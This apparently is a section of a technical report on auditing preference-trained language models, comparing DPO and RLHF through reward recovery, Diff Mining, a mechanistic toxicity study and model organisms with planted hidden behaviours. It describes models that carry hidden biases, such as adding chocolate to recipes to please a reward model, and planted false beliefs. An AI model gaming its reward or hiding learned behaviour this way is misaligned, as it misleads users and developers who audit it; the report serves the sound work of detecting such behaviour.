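The recovered reward classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues then used it to train new policies. The table shows how often the policies produced toxic text on a set of difficult prompts.

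| Policy | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Trained on the true reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Trained on a reward recovered from a badly trained policy | 16.5% | 23.6% |

The last row shows why the policy needs its own audit. The smaller model's original reinforcement learning had gone badly, and the reward recovered from its behaviour classified no better than guessing, although the reward model used to train it was sound.

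The experiment was too easy as a test of auditing, though. The researchers chose pairs that contrasted toxic and non-toxic text, so any method that learned to tell the two apart would seem to recover the right reward. An auditor who didn't already suspect toxicity wouldn't know which pairs to use.

Many different rewards can also explain the same behaviour. Some differ only in scale or by a constant for each prompt, but limited data creates a more serious ambiguity. If a policy's answers have become both longer and more polite, a reward for length and a reward for politeness explain them equally well. An auditor can distinguish between the two only with prompts where the answers show one trait without the other.

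Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 passes through the data, and eight of them classified text about equally well. Some of the eight mainly penalized toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose among plausible reward functions or combine them. It is more of a problem for an auditor, because reward functions that match on the test sentences may differ on the behaviour that matters.

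The tests did not include a DPO-trained model, for which the implicit reward already solves the basic problem of recovering a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning could still be useful if the auditor has only the model's outputs, or wants the reward expressed in terms of human-readable traits.

### Comparing the policy with its reference model

Diff Mining, the method that Kocher and colleagues propose, looks for words that training has made more likely, even in text that has nothing to do with the training. Both models read the same ordinary web pages. At each position, the auditor compares the raw scores they give to every possible next token $v$:

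$$\Delta^v(x) = \text{score}_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x) - \text{score}_{\text{original}}(v \mid x)$$

At each position, the method records the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists across all positions. The suggested settings use the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 positions. The auditor then reads the most frequent tokens and guesses what they have in common.

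Diff Mining suits DPO well because DPO's loss already requires the reference model. At any one position, β times the difference between the two models' raw scores for a token equals that token's implicit reward plus a constant that is the same for every token. For a DPO-trained model, Diff Mining therefore lists the tokens that most often have the highest implicit reward. This is much like the search through a reward model's vocabulary, but one pass through each model covers every token at a position. RLHF also starts from a reference model, so an auditor can use Diff Mining there too.

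Kocher and colleagues tried it on an open copy of the model with 52 hidden biases, built on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The most frequent tokens were variants of "AI", which fits the theme of AI reward models. "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases, was among the top 100 tokens at 15% of positions, and "chocolate" was at 12.5%. The tokens gave clues to at least a third of the biases.

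Using different texts revealed more. Multilingual text produced a long list of colours, which matched reward models' bias towards Spanish answers containing a colour word. School mathematics problems produced "odds" and "probability", which matched a bias about how to write probabilities.

The researchers already knew all 52 biases when they matched the tokens to them. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would know to ask about chocolate, but would still have to discover that the model adds it to recipes to please a reward model. Some matches are loose, such as "math" for a bias towards reassuring users that mathematics can be hard. The list also included common words like "for" and "in".

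Kocher and colleagues also tested whether Diff Mining's tokens help an investigator. They used small Qwen3 models trained on documents with false facts about baking cakes, in some cases mixed with up to twice as much unrelated text. An AI agent based on GPT-5 questioned each model before and after this training and guessed what the training had been about. The agent did better with Diff Mining's tokens than with those from an earlier method, at every proportion of unrelated text tested. These models learned from documents rather than preference pairs, so the test doesn't show how well Diff Mining works after DPO.

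### Looking at what DPO changed inside

An early study by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined a DPO-trained model directly. They first looked for the parts of GPT-2 Medium that produce toxic text. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal representations, and it was 94% accurate. The classifier gave them a direction in those representations that corresponds to toxicity.

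They then searched the model's weights for vectors that point the same way. Each layer contains thousands of pairs of vectors, called keys and values. When the current representation matches a key, the layer adds the corresponding value to the representation, which makes certain words more likely. Some of the values they found mainly promoted swear words, and others mainly promoted insults such as "idiots" and "losers".

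Next, they trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, stopping after about 6,000 pairs. Its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights had hardly changed, and the toxic values were still there. Small changes across many layers had shifted the representations so that they matched the toxic keys less often.

To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied just seven of the toxic keys by ten, so that they responded more strongly.

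| Model | Toxicity score | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, with seven keys enlarged | 0.458 | 23.3 |

The toxicity came back completely, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. DPO had taught the model to bypass its toxic vectors without removing them. An auditor couldn't have learned this from the preference data or from a reward model, which would have scored the trained model's polite answers highly.

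The experiment is partly circular. Lee and colleagues used their toxicity classifier to generate the toxic half of the training pairs, so it is less surprising that DPO moved the model along the direction the classifier had found. They also knew what they were looking for, and GPT-2 Medium is very small by current standards. The study shows that an auditor can trace a known change inside a DPO-trained model, but finding an unknown one is much harder.

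### Does the training method affect how readable a model is?

If DPO made models harder to interpret, that would be another argument against it. Researchers study how easily models can be interpreted by training a model organism, a model with a planted behaviour, and checking whether a tool can find that behaviour.

Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours in two models with about 1 billion parameters each: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training recipes, some with DPO and some with supervised fine-tuning, and adjusted the recipes so that versions of the same model showed a given behaviour about equally often. Any difference in readability should come mostly from how the model acquired the behaviour.

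One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It led to a correct identification 41% of the time on average across all the directly trained models, but only 11% of the time for models that learned the behaviour from altered pairs within an ordinary DPO stage. The behaviour of these models was also among the hardest to identify by steering, which amplifies the internal differences between two models while one of them generates text.

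The difficulty may come more from the training data than from the DPO loss, so these results don't show that DPO hides behaviour better than other methods would. In the least readable models, the planted behaviour was one small part of a large and varied dataset, as an accidental bias would be. The ordinary DPO stage also wasn't always among the hardest cases for a third tool, the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activity into likely next words. The tools generally worked better when a model was compared with its reference, so developers should keep the reference model whichever training method they use.

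In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied how much training a behaviour into a model damages the rest of the model. They used DPO to retrain 80 published models, each of which followed a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. The originals, made by supervised fine-tuning, had lost some of their ability to chat, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the base model's. The DPO versions stayed much closer to the base model. When retraining restored more of a model's general ability, the logit lens also tended to become better at revealing its rule.

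They saw the same pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, where the logit lens worked better on models that scored higher on general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). This would suggest that DPO can make a model easier to interpret, at least with the logit lens.

But the pattern didn't hold consistently in their own models. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have a medical bias related to gender, age or race, and an AI auditor investigated 163 of them. For the race bias, a tool similar to the logit lens revealed more about the bias in models with more medical knowledge. For the gender bias, it revealed less in models that were better at chatting. The auditor's success without internal tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, so a developer should probably read the reasoning first.

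Wang and colleagues report that their measures correlate with auditing success, but they don't claim causation. Their results and those of Szablewski and colleagues make it likely that training affects how readable a model is, but whether it makes the model easier or harder to read depends on the behaviour and the tool. Both studies compare DPO with supervised fine-tuning, and neither shows whether a DPO-trained model is harder to audit than one trained with RLHF.

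### Following a length bias through both routes

Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good answers, one of them 100 words longer, and choose the longer one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the extra 100 words add log 1.5, or about 0.4, to the reward. At β = 0.1, this small difference multiplies the odds of the longer answer under the optimal policy by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, so if the reference model wrote the longer answer 20% of the time, the optimal policy writes it 94% of the time. RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, so both would exaggerate the bias this much if training reached that optimum.

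An auditor could find the bias at several points.

| Stage | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The longer answer wins 60% of equally good pairs | The same |
| Before policy training | The reward model gives longer answers about 0.4 more | Nothing to test, unless the developer trains a reward model as a check |
| During policy training | New answers get longer | Visible only if the developer generates answers |
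| Finished policy | Answers are longer than the reference model's | The same |

An auditor would first see the bias in the data under both methods. With 1,000 equally good pairs, the sampling error on the 60% would be about 1.5 points, so the bias would be unmistakable. Finding such pairs is harder, because someone has to judge quality without being swayed by length.

A reward model makes the next test much easier. The auditor takes some answers, adds 100 words of repetition to each, and scores both versions. If the padded versions score higher, the reward model has learned to favour length itself. If repetition doesn't raise the score but added facts do, it has learned to favour detail, which may be what the developer wanted. The developer can then correct the reward model before training a policy on it.

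The same test is less reliable on a DPO-trained model. The implicit reward adds up a score for every token of the padding, so the result could depend on which words the auditor used. Trying several kinds of padding would help, but it is simpler to have the policy and the reference model answer the same few hundred prompts and compare the lengths of their answers. If the policy's answers are longer, this comparison can't show whether the labels favoured length, the labels favoured detail, or the change was a side effect of training.

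Diff Mining might miss the bias toward longer answers because it lists only tokens whose scores have risen, and a model with this bias mainly gives a lower score to the token that ends an answer. The method might still pick up phrases that introduce another point. An auditor who already suspected a length bias could check the ending token's score directly.

To correct the bias in RLHF, the developer can subtract a length penalty from the reward and repeat only the reinforcement learning stage. In DPO, the developer has to rebalance the pairs or change the loss, then train the policy again. A developer who plans to use DPO can avoid some of that work by first training a small reward model on the pairs and giving it the padding test.
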